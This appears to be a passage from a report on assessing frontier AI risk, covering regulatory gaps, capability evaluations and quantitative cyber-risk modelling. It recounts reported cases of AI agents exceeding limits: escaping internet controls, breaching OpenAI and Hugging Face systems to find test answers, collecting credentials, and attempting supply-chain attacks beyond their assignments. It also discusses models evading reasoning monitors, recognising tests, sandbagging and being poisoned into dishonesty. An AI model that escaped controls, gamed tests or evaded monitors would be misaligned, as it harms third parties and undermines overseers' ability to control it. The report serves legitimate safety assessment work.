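Many countries have preferred to let existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes the result in Australia, where the Therapeutic Goods Administration was best placed to handle AI in medical devices and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority to handle AI in aircraft, but nobody was responsible for general-purpose AI. Australia's Productivity Commission had asked the government to hold off on new rules for high-risk AI until it had worked out which risks existing regulators could manage. The article tries to answer that question using a survey of 64 experts, and calls for a new national institute to test models.

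The article argues for new powers, but the gap it describes is easy to see with the coding model. A medical regulator could examine a device that contained the model, and a financial regulator could ask a bank how it used the model on its payment system. Each would see only one application, and neither would be responsible for testing the model's skill at cyberattacks or inspecting the developer's own network. The EU now has an AI Office for general-purpose models, so this cause is weaker there than in 2021.

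### Risks that seemed too speculative

Sherman and Eisenberg's 2023 template had a category for long-term and existential risk, but described these risks as speculative and as something future advanced systems might pose. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile covered only risks for which there was already empirical evidence and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

Early frameworks had a sensible reason to leave out risks that lacked evidence, since speculation could distract a company from the discrimination or data leaks it was already causing. But a lack of evidence is a poor guide to an event's probability if nobody has looked for evidence, or if the models that could cause the event do not exist yet. A framework that requires evidence may therefore leave out a risk until it causes an accident.

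The template listed a language model that started to acquire resources for itself as one example of a remote possibility. Three years later at OpenAI, some agents trying to cheat on a test stopped working on their own assignments and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. The incident shows that assessors could have studied this behaviour as a practical security problem, though it is not evidence that human extinction is likely.

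### Assessment that starts at release

Those tests took place inside the company, at a stage that many frameworks barely covered. The adopted AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the Model Report under the EU's Code isn't due until then. Companies' own rules were similar. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reached the "High" capability threshold needed sufficient safeguards before deployment. Only the top threshold, "Critical", required safeguards during development whatever the company planned to do with the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to meet Californian and EU law, covers models the company has deployed externally and, "in some cases", internal ones that might get around human oversight.

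Focusing on released models makes sense if customers are the main source of danger, because a model in a laboratory has few users and the company knows who they are. But an agent with access to the company's network can do damage without any customers, and a developer usually tests new models before it has finished training them to behave well or decided which safeguards they need.

#### The Hugging Face incident

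In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with weaker safeguards than it uses for the public. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. No human directed them to do this, and they were mainly looking for the answers to their test.

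Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model of similar size, played a smaller part. The difficulty of the test seems to have mattered a great deal. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents that drove the incident were also using extremely large amounts of reasoning effort. A model that behaves acceptably on a task it can solve may therefore behave quite differently on one it can't, which also makes it harder to assess as a finished product.

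There had been warnings since late May, when an OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access and unapproved communication between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The people who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how significant the earlier signs were. They made repairs, and the tests resumed. Within a week, agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI connected its own tests to the breach only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

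OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. The extra monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

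*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website, mentions security incidents at two other developers, Anthropic and Meta. In Meta's case, a model under development hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company set up its test incorrectly. A profile of internal use would therefore need to cover use at outside testing companies.

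#### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training. According to company timings reported by Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also links the pause to the model's internet access.

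An early Associated Press report, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), dated the decision to 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that other agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites during the summer. OpenAI later said the pause began on 20 September. Public reports may therefore mix several incidents together, and an assessor who relied on them could easily record the wrong cause.

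The response was much faster than in July, when agents had been active in Hugging Face's systems for days before OpenAI noticed, but it may have been slow by OpenAI's own standard. Under the company's August rules, staff should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a highest-priority alert within 30 minutes.

### What a release-stage profile would have caught

Suppose OpenAI had written an excellent risk profile of every model it released, but of no others. Its profile of GPT-5.6 Sol could have described the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Testers might also have recorded a tendency to cheat on hard tasks. Since the research model was of similar size, a careful reader could have guessed that it would have the same skill and perhaps the same tendency.

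The research model would have had no profile, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. The model in the September incident was still in training. Even Sol's profile would have described the version that customers use, with its refusals and monitoring. It probably would not have covered the facts that mattered most in July: how securely OpenAI isolated its test computers, what would happen if separate agents began to communicate, and when staff should stop a test.

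Capability thresholds also have a weakness during testing. A developer runs hacking tests partly to find out whether a model is dangerous enough to need the strictest safeguards, but if it is, those safeguards should already be in place for the tests. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought the July incident might show that OpenAI had already passed its "Critical" threshold, at which its framework calls for a halt to development. A profile written before the tests could avoid this problem by basing the safeguards on the worst result the testers consider plausible.

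An internal profile would not have been enough by itself. OpenAI's staff had seen some of the warning signs, but the information did not reach the right people or did not persuade them. Still, a profile that listed unapproved communication between agents as a reason to stop would have given the staff on call in June a clearer basis for their decision.

OpenAI has since moved in this direction. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different controls for research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust the model's training to prevent harm.

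### The case for assessment by use

Frameworks organised by use have the advantage of catching common harms. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, all of which set out how the company manages *catastrophic* risks. A developer could follow such a framework and still sell a model that ranked job applicants by race. By contrast, the EU's 2021 proposal classed hiring systems as high-risk from the start and would have required their providers to meet requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

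CDT worried in 2024 that public excitement about generative AI would lead companies to study language models and neglect the basic work of managing any AI system. Its letter cites a KPMG survey in which only 19% of organisations thought they had enough in-house expertise to manage AI risk. CDT also warned that if assessors rank harms mainly by the number of people affected, they will underinvest in harms to already marginalised groups. Thresholds for catastrophe, such as California's 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, have this effect. CDT wanted NIST to treat generative AI within general risk management, which is roughly what NIST did when it added a profile to its existing framework.

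Rules tied to computing power or capability also go out of date. Suppose that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of skill by two-thirds each year. A model that first needed 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations would need only 2 × 10²⁴ two years later, a fifth of the EU's threshold, yet be just as good at finding software flaws. The threshold also leaves out the computing power a model uses after training, and reasoning effort after training was important in the Hugging Face incident. The EU and California also set different thresholds, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's but below California's. The Commission can change its threshold without a new law, but somebody has to notice that it is out of date.

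Capability thresholds are closer to what assessors care about, but they can age just as fast. By August 2026, OpenAI was saying it needed an approach that went beyond its 2025 framework. A list of sensitive uses lasts longer because, for example, employers will still be choosing among job applicants in ten years, whatever kind of model they use.

These are good reasons to keep assessing models by use, but much weaker reasons to rely on that alone. The people most likely to cause a catastrophe with a model will not declare their purpose, and in July nobody had chosen the harmful use.

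### Principle or timing?

NIST's framework missed the most advanced models mostly because of its timing. It already allowed for general-purpose models, catastrophic risks and action during development, and NIST added much of the missing detail once generative AI was in wide use. NIST left out speculative risks partly because there was far less evidence about autonomous agents in 2024 than there is now.

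The EU's proposal is harder to excuse on grounds of timing. OpenAI had introduced GPT-3, a language model that could do many kinds of task, in 2020, and by November 2021 the Council knew enough about general-purpose systems to write an exemption for them. The proposal's mistake was to base its strictest rules almost entirely on a system's intended purpose. Starting at release was also a mistake of principle, and it lasted longer. Legislators and companies kept release as the main trigger in 2024 and 2025, when developers were already using unreleased models in their own work.

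These mistakes can be corrected while keeping the older method. An employer who uses the coding model to sort job applications needs an assessment of that use, much as the Commission imagined in 2021. The developer needs a different assessment, which should be ready before the model is first tested with network access.

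## What can tests of a model show about its risk?

The developer needs to assess the coding model's risk before giving it network access, and much of the evidence will come from capability evaluations. If a model succeeds in such a test, the assessors know it can do something dangerous under certain conditions. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, and neither result shows how often people will be harmed.

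### How a capability evaluation works

Suppose assessors worry that a criminal group could use the model to break into a hospital's network and lock its patient records. They first write out the pathway to harm. The attackers would have to find a way into the network, move from one computer to others, and take control of the records before anyone stopped them. The assessors then choose which steps to test. If they test only the first, even a perfect score will provide little evidence about whether the group could reach the records.

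Next, they design the tasks. A short challenge might ask the model to find the flaw in one program. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, has a range called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and an attack of 32 steps. Short challenges make it easier to see which skill a model lacks, but a model could pass every one and still lose track of what it is doing in a long attack.

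Tests also become less informative as they age. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Once several models get full marks, the test can't show which of them is best. A model may also have read about older flaws during training.

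The assessors then try to get the best performance they can from the model, which researchers call *elicitation*. They give it suitable tools, clear instructions, plenty of computing power and several attempts. The scoring rule matters here. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is

$$1-(1-0.2)^5 \approx 67\%$$

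The same model could score 20% or 67%, depending on whether the test allows one attempt or several. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one when an attacker has only one chance.

A score also needs a baseline. AISI estimates that a human expert would take roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. Testing an earlier model on the same range shows how fast the technology is improving. To measure uplift directly, assessors have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't, as OpenAI tried to do in its study of biological threats.

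Assessors should test a model with its safeguards on as well as off, to see how hard the safeguards are to defeat. In OpenAI's tests of cyber *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, down from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and ten from one account ought to attract attention, so the developer's monitoring matters as well as the refusals.

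Finally, the assessors compare the results with a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. No test score corresponds exactly to this definition, which doesn't specify how many systems count as "many". After early tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level. Being unable to rule out a level requires much less evidence than proving that a model has reached it, so a developer can apply its strictest safeguards before testing is complete.

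### The Zero Energy study

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the range was built to test whether a model could discover and exploit a way through a network in which nobody had planted one. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

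The network has separate areas for corporate, management and research computers, with many of the protections that security specialists recommend. Each model started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no login details for it. AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the research area and gave it no further help. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, report these results:

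| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the Zero Energy range took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) compares the result with one from April, when Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small network with weak defences.

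Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. But at $168 an attempt, the difference between 78% and 100% would hardly matter to an attacker. The difference between this model's results and Sol's is also far too large to be luck.

The test's conditions limit what can be concluded from it. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automatic protection software but no security staff or AI system to respond to an attack. This is a serious omission, since an alert security team would have a lot of time to notice an intruder who needs 15 hours.

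An error in the network's setup also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers, so the study is poor evidence about that step. AISI had turned off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates.

Other differences from real life could have made the test harder than many real attacks. Zero Energy had no employees who might open a harmful email attachment and no forgotten old computers. AISI also thought better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

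AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. The results quite closely match the part of the threshold about new attacks on well-protected targets. But results from one small network are weak evidence for the other part, which concerns many real critical systems.

Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, seems at first to contradict this. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success in Irregular's simulated network attacks, but did not successfully attack a "fully hardened" target. The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular also tested evasion, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as Sol's 51%, although it was clearly better at finding and exploiting flaws. The gap between the two models might therefore have been smaller if Zero Energy had had a security team.

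### The Shanghai results

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's February 2026 report covers a wider range of dangers, using older models. The table gives some of Liu and colleagues' results for four of the five areas they updated.

| Area | Test | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Ten models attacked 32 simulated targets | Overall scores from 0.012 (Grok-4) to 0.335 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), out of 1 |
| Persuasion | Ten models tried to change another AI model's opinion or vote | Opinions: 82% success (Doubao-Seed-1.8) to 99% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro). Votes: 65% (GPT-5.2) to 94% (Doubao-Seed-1.8) |
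| Deception | Researchers retrained four open-weight models on data that included wrong medical answers | With only 1% bad data, dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in Qwen3-235B and 24 in Seed-OSS-36B |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Eleven models acted as agents that learned from records of their earlier successes | In customer service, GPT-5.2's unsafe actions rose from 0% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at 0% |

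The fifth area is self-replication, an agent's ability to put a working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision. The laboratory added a scenario in which the agent faces repeated threats of termination.

The cyber score combines four kinds of task, from single flaws to targets behind a firewall. No model completed the longest attack, in which it had to break into one part of a network and use it to reach another. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but in their scores three models each have one success in three on the firewall tasks. Without that success, Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score would fall from 0.335 to about 0.27. It would still be the highest, but readers of a profile that gave only the total would not know that the score is in doubt.

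The persuasion scores, which look alarming, come from tests in which the models tried to persuade another AI model. Liu and colleagues think that models give in easily because developers train them to please users. When the laboratory trained two models to resist, the average change in their opinions fell by 62% and 49%. The original scores may therefore reflect the listener's weakness as much as the persuader's skill. In an earlier experiment that the laboratory ran with people, more capable models were generally more persuasive.

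The test of agents' memories is closer to a realistic accident. An agent might notice that customers rated it highly when it offered refunds, and start offering refunds the company had not authorised. The test covered only 40 cases across four kinds of work, so the percentages are rough. Reminding the agents about safety helped in some kinds of work but left GPT-5.2 at 100% in customer service.

The laboratory's "yellow line" and "red line" are meant to turn such measurements into decisions. Its 2025 report put every recent model in the green or yellow zone, below the red lines. Most were yellow for persuasion, and all were green for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research. For deception and self-replication, most were green, but some reasoning models were yellow. AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, the laboratory's summary of the 2026 results, gives scores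 but puts no model in a zone. It reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.335, for example, but not whether a model with that score needs stronger safeguards.

### Concordia AI's monitoring platform

A report published every few months can't keep up with new models. Concordia AI runs a platform that tracks models from many developers over time. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control. It scores dangerous capabilities and safety separately, then combines the two in a risk index, so a very capable model with strong safeguards can have a lower index than a less capable model with poor ones.

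A simplified index, which is not Concordia AI's own formula, shows the advantage and the danger of doing this:

$$\text{risk index}=\text{capability}\times(1-\text{safety})$$

Suppose a risk index multiplies a model's capability score by the share of harmful requests it doesn't refuse. A model that scores 80 for capability and refuses 90% of harmful requests has an index of 8, and so does a model that scores 20 and refuses 60%. Without safeguards, the first model's index would rise to 80 and the second's to 20. For a model on the developer's servers, the index may be a fair guide to the danger from ordinary customers. For an open-weight model, the capability score is a better guide because users can remove the safeguards.

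The platform's indices had risen severalfold by August 2026, but people can't tell from an index alone whether greater capabilities or weaker safeguards caused a rise. If capabilities caused it, the people who defend hospitals and banks need to prepare for stronger attacks. Developers could reverse much of a rise caused by weaker safeguards by training their models better.

### When a model recognises a test

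A model could behave well because it has recognised a test, and behave differently in real work. This is a problem for tests of what a model *tends* to do. Tests of what it *can* do are fairly safe from it, because a model can't fake breaking into a well-built simulated network, even if it knows the network is simulated.

OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reported increased signs that the model could detect when it was being evaluated. This makes good results weaker evidence of low risk, though it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything.

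An invented example shows by how much. Suppose the assessors think it equally likely that an agent always respects its permissions or that it does so only when it recognises a test. In the second case, it breaks the rules in 5% of the tasks that it takes to be real. They give it 100 tasks and see no violations. If the agent can't recognise tests, a rule-breaking agent would have had only a 0.6% chance of such a clean record:

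$$0.95^{100}\approx 0.006$$

The assessors could then be more than 99% confident that the agent is trustworthy. But if a rule-breaking agent recognises 90% of tests, it would break the rules in only 0.5% of the tasks and have a 61% chance of a clean record. The assessors' confidence should then rise only from 50% to 62%. More tests of the same kind help slowly, and they don't help at all if the agent recognises every test.

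One way to look for the problem is to change what the model believes about its situation. The Shanghai laboratory gave models harmful requests in two stages, telling them that the first was monitored and the second was not. Most models behaved much the same in both stages, but some advanced reasoning models showed moderate signs of deception. The method's weakness is that a clever model may suspect the "unmonitored" stage is also a test.

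Evidence from real work is more convincing. OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, before using a model internally. It also monitors the model's work from start to finish, including its written reasoning. But the November system card reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, so assessors can't treat a clean monitoring record as conclusive either.

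Models could also fail a capability test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers instructed models to reach a particular, lower score on a standard exam. The models that were best at following instructions and reasoning were also the most susceptible to such instructions. This shows that models can underperform when told to, not that they do it on their own initiative. Still, it is another reason to trust a passed capability test more than a failed one.

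### Do tests exaggerate the danger?

A common criticism of capability evaluations is that their artificial settings make models look more dangerous than they are. Many hacking tests in effect reveal that the target has a flaw, which a real attacker rarely knows in advance. Liu and colleagues therefore included networks that mixed vulnerable machines with safe ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.59 on single vulnerable machines but 0.37 on the networks, and Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 0.47 to 0.16. The tasks also differed in other ways, but many agents wasted effort on the safe machines.

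Tests can also understate the danger if assessors make only a weak attempt to draw out the model's ability. In February, Liu and colleagues wrote that the strategic reasoning needed for a long attack was beyond current models. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack. Because the models and networks differed, nobody can say how much of the change came from better elicitation. But the Shanghai laboratory stopped each attempt after at most 150 steps, whereas GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens. A careful profile in February would have said that no tested model completed the attack within the step limit, not that models were unable to complete it.

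The same test can overstate a model's risk in one way and understate it in another. Zero Energy probably overstated the danger by leaving out human defenders and understated it by giving the models no human help. Which error matters more depends on the decision. A developer choosing safeguards before giving an agent network access should worry more about underestimating the risk, because that mistake could be hard to undo. An insurer predicting next year's losses needs to avoid both errors.

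### What capability tests leave out

The most important thing that tests of a model leave out is the people who would use its capabilities. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen this increase since September. AI made the attackers faster, more persistent and cheaper to run, partly because capable open models cost so little. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker would have lacked. A test of the most advanced model would have missed the rise in attacks, because the rise depended on what criminals could easily get.

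Capability can also rise well before harm does. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November AI was helping software companies find far more flaws than before, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed and scale of attacks but thinks it unlikely to change attackers' goals.

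Risk depends just as much on how well the targets are defended. A model that can take over Zero Energy might fail against a bank whose staff constantly watch the network, while a far weaker model might succeed against a hospital that hasn't updated its software for a year. To learn which situation is more common, an assessor would have to study banks and hospitals as well as the model.

*Behaviour over long use* is difficult to test because small tests usually miss rare events. If an agent does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, a test with 100 tasks has a 90% chance of missing it, but a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day would have about ten cases a day. A test can also reveal behaviour it wasn't designed to measure. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent testers saw the model go beyond the scope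 of its assignments. That is evidence about its tendencies, even though the tests were of its hacking skills.

*Combinations of models and tools* can quickly make a test result obsolete. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a comparison by the consultancy Booz Allen in which adding inexpensive software removed the differences between models. An attacker can also buy the software, or use several models for different parts of an attack. Booz Allen believes that real attacks still lag behind benchmark results, which gives defenders some time. It also sells a product for disrupting AI attacks, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the threat.

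### Which fields can a test fill?

The Zero Energy study is unusually thorough, but it could fill only part of a risk profile of GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Field | What the study provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Version and access | A pre-release version with cyber safeguards off | The versions and tools that customers have |
| Capabilities | Strong evidence that the model can take over one well-protected network | Results against active defenders and other targets |
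| Tendencies | Little, because AISI told the model to attack | Behaviour when nobody has asked for an attack |
| Threat actors | Nothing | Who would want to use the model, and with what resources |
| Pathways to harm | The middle steps of an attack | The first break-in and the damage afterwards |
| Safeguards | Nothing about the model's own | Jailbreak tests and monitoring records |
| Likelihood and severity | Success rate and cost per attempt, which a risk model can use | Numbers of attackers, defences and losses |
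| Uncertainty | Number of runs and known faults in the test | How closely real networks resemble the range |
| Untested areas | A list of the study's own limits | Dangers outside cyberattacks |
| Independence | A government assessor, separate from the developer | The terms on which the assessor got access |
| Revision | Evidence that an older model's results soon become a poor guide | A date and triggers for the next assessment |

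Other tests could fill some of the gaps. For example, OpenAI's jailbreak results belong under safeguards, and observations of agents at work belong under tendencies. No test of the model could fill the field for threat actors, because that field requires information about people.

The revision date should also take other companies' models into account. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months. If that gap held, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. Anyone with enough computing power could then use those capabilities without safeguards, so a hospital reading the profile today would have only a few months to improve its defences.

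## How can likelihood and severity be estimated?

To turn a model's score in a hacking test into a risk estimate, an assessor has to combine it with figures for the attackers, their targets and the damage. The assessor then compares the result with the damage the same attackers would do without the model.

### A simple cyber estimate

In this invented example, 20 criminal groups each attack hospitals five times a year. Four per cent of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $10 million of damage. The expected loss, in millions of dollars a year, is

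$$20\times 5\times 0.04\times 10=40$$

The groups then start using the imaginary coding model. It saves them time, so each group makes eight attempts a year, and it makes them better at breaking in, so 8% of attempts succeed:

$$20\times 8\times 0.08\times 10=128$$

The model has added $88 million a year to the expected loss. But the success rate is very hard to estimate from tests on a simulated network. If the assessors know only that the rate is between 2% and 16%, the expected loss could be from $32 million to $256 million a year. The lower figure is less than the original $40 million, so they could not be sure that the model had increased the expected loss. Because this uncertainty comes from the success rate, the assessors would learn more from a test against real hospital defences than from a more accurate count of criminal groups.

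Assessors also have to state which event the probability refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same AI system can seem to have a low or a high probability of causing harm, depending on how the assessor defines the event. In this example, each attack has an 8% chance of success, but if the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of the year's 160 attacks succeeds is more than 99.99%.

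### SaferAI's six steps

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, has developed this kind of calculation into a general method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain its six steps in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They intend the method for all four risks that the EU's Code requires companies to assess, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*.

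The first step is to *choose scenarios*. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method, which gave 560 possible scenarios. They kept those that were realistic and common in the past, and in which they expected AI to make a difference. This left nine, ranging from phishing emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

The second is to *split each scenario into parts*. As in the hospital example, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The probability of success is usually the most complicated, so the researchers split it again into the stages of an attack. They took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods that lists 14 objectives, such as getting into a network or moving from one computer to another. An attack succeeds only if every necessary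 stage does:

$$P(\text{success})=P(s_1)\times P(s_2\mid s_1)\times\cdots\times P(s_n\mid s_{n-1})$$

Each term is the probability that a stage succeeds if the one before it did. The 4% in the hospital example could come from a 25% chance of getting in, a 50% chance of gaining an administrator's powers, a 40% chance of reaching the patient records and an 80% chance of locking them. Now suppose the coding model gives attackers a second, independent way in, which works 20% of the time. Their chance of getting in by at least one of the two routes is

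$$1-(1-0.25)(1-0.20)=40\%$$

If the model also raised their chance of reaching the records from 40% to 50%, the overall success rate would double to 8%, so two modest improvements can have a large combined effect.

Splitting a question into parts makes each part easier to answer, but it can introduce errors. An expert who is asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on how often they do so by any route. If the expert is asked only about particular routes, the estimate leaves out the others.

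The third step is to *estimate the baseline*, the risk if attackers got no useful help from AI. The researchers used past incidents, police reports and security companies' data. These sources are patchy because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks. An expert in the field then reviewed each set of figures. To test this kind of review, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

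The fourth is to *choose indicators* of what a model can do. The researchers used benchmarks because they are cheap to run on every new model. They picked two from more than 20: Cybench, which has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. Neither tests how well a model can trick an employee into giving away a password, although some of the nine scenarios depend on that.

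The fifth is to *estimate uplift*, which means linking the benchmarks to the parts of the scenario. The researchers asked cybersecurity experts questions of this form: if a certain task is the hardest a model can reliably solve, how likely is this kind of group to get through this stage of the attack using the model? The experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers and made a second round of estimates. This is slow because one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert. Nine experts did it for ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds.

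The sixth is to *combine the estimates* without losing the uncertainty. The researchers turned each expert's answers into a curve that shows how likely the expert thinks each value is. For quantities such as the number of attempts, they used a curve whose mean is

$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lowest and highest values and $m$ is the most likely one. If the number of attempts could be anywhere from 5 to 17 but is most likely 8, the mean is 9. The expected loss in the hospital example would then be $144 million instead of $128 million, because there is more room for the number to be too low than too high.

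A computer then picks one of the experts at random, draws a value for each part of the scenario from that expert's curves, and calculates the loss. It repeats this many times, a technique called *Monte Carlo simulation*. The results might show a 10% chance that the expected loss is above $200 million a year. This describes the experts' uncertainty about the average loss, while the loss in any single year would also depend on luck.

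### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of October 2025 increased the expected loss. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. When the researchers assumed a model that could solve every task in both benchmarks, the losses were significantly higher still.

The expected loss fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the researchers think the simulation itself caused part of the fall, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. If the baseline allows for a few enormous losses and the new estimate does not, the average falls even if AI has changed nothing. So these two results are weak evidence that AI makes such attacks less harmful.

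The researchers also calculated how much each part contributed to the change. Because the parts multiply, they compared logarithms. In the hospital example, attempts rose by a factor of 1.6 and the success rate by a factor of 2, so the share due to attempts is

$$\frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 3.2}\approx 40\%$$

and the success rate accounts for the other 60%. Hospitals could use this to decide where to spend money. In SaferAI's scenarios, no single part was the main cause throughout, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest. The simulated experts thought that the risk of being caught and a shortage of equipment would limit it.

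For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the researchers could compare the simulated experts with human ones. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, by up to 70%. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' figures. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be far too low, since they rely entirely on simulated experts. The human experts also made mistakes. One apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower.

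Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They assumed that attackers have full use of the model, with no working safeguards, and that defenders do not respond. Both assumptions tend to overstate the risk. They also excluded entirely new kinds of attack, which understates it. The results are also old, from a time when the best models could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. After Zero Energy, the figures for a model that solves every task are probably a better guide to the present.

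Even so, this kind of model can show roughly what a safeguard is worth. If an identity check kept 15 of the 20 criminal groups from using the coding model, those 15 would still cause $30 million of expected damage a year by their old methods, and the other five would cause $32 million with the model's help. The total would be $62 million instead of $128 million.

### Rare but enormous losses

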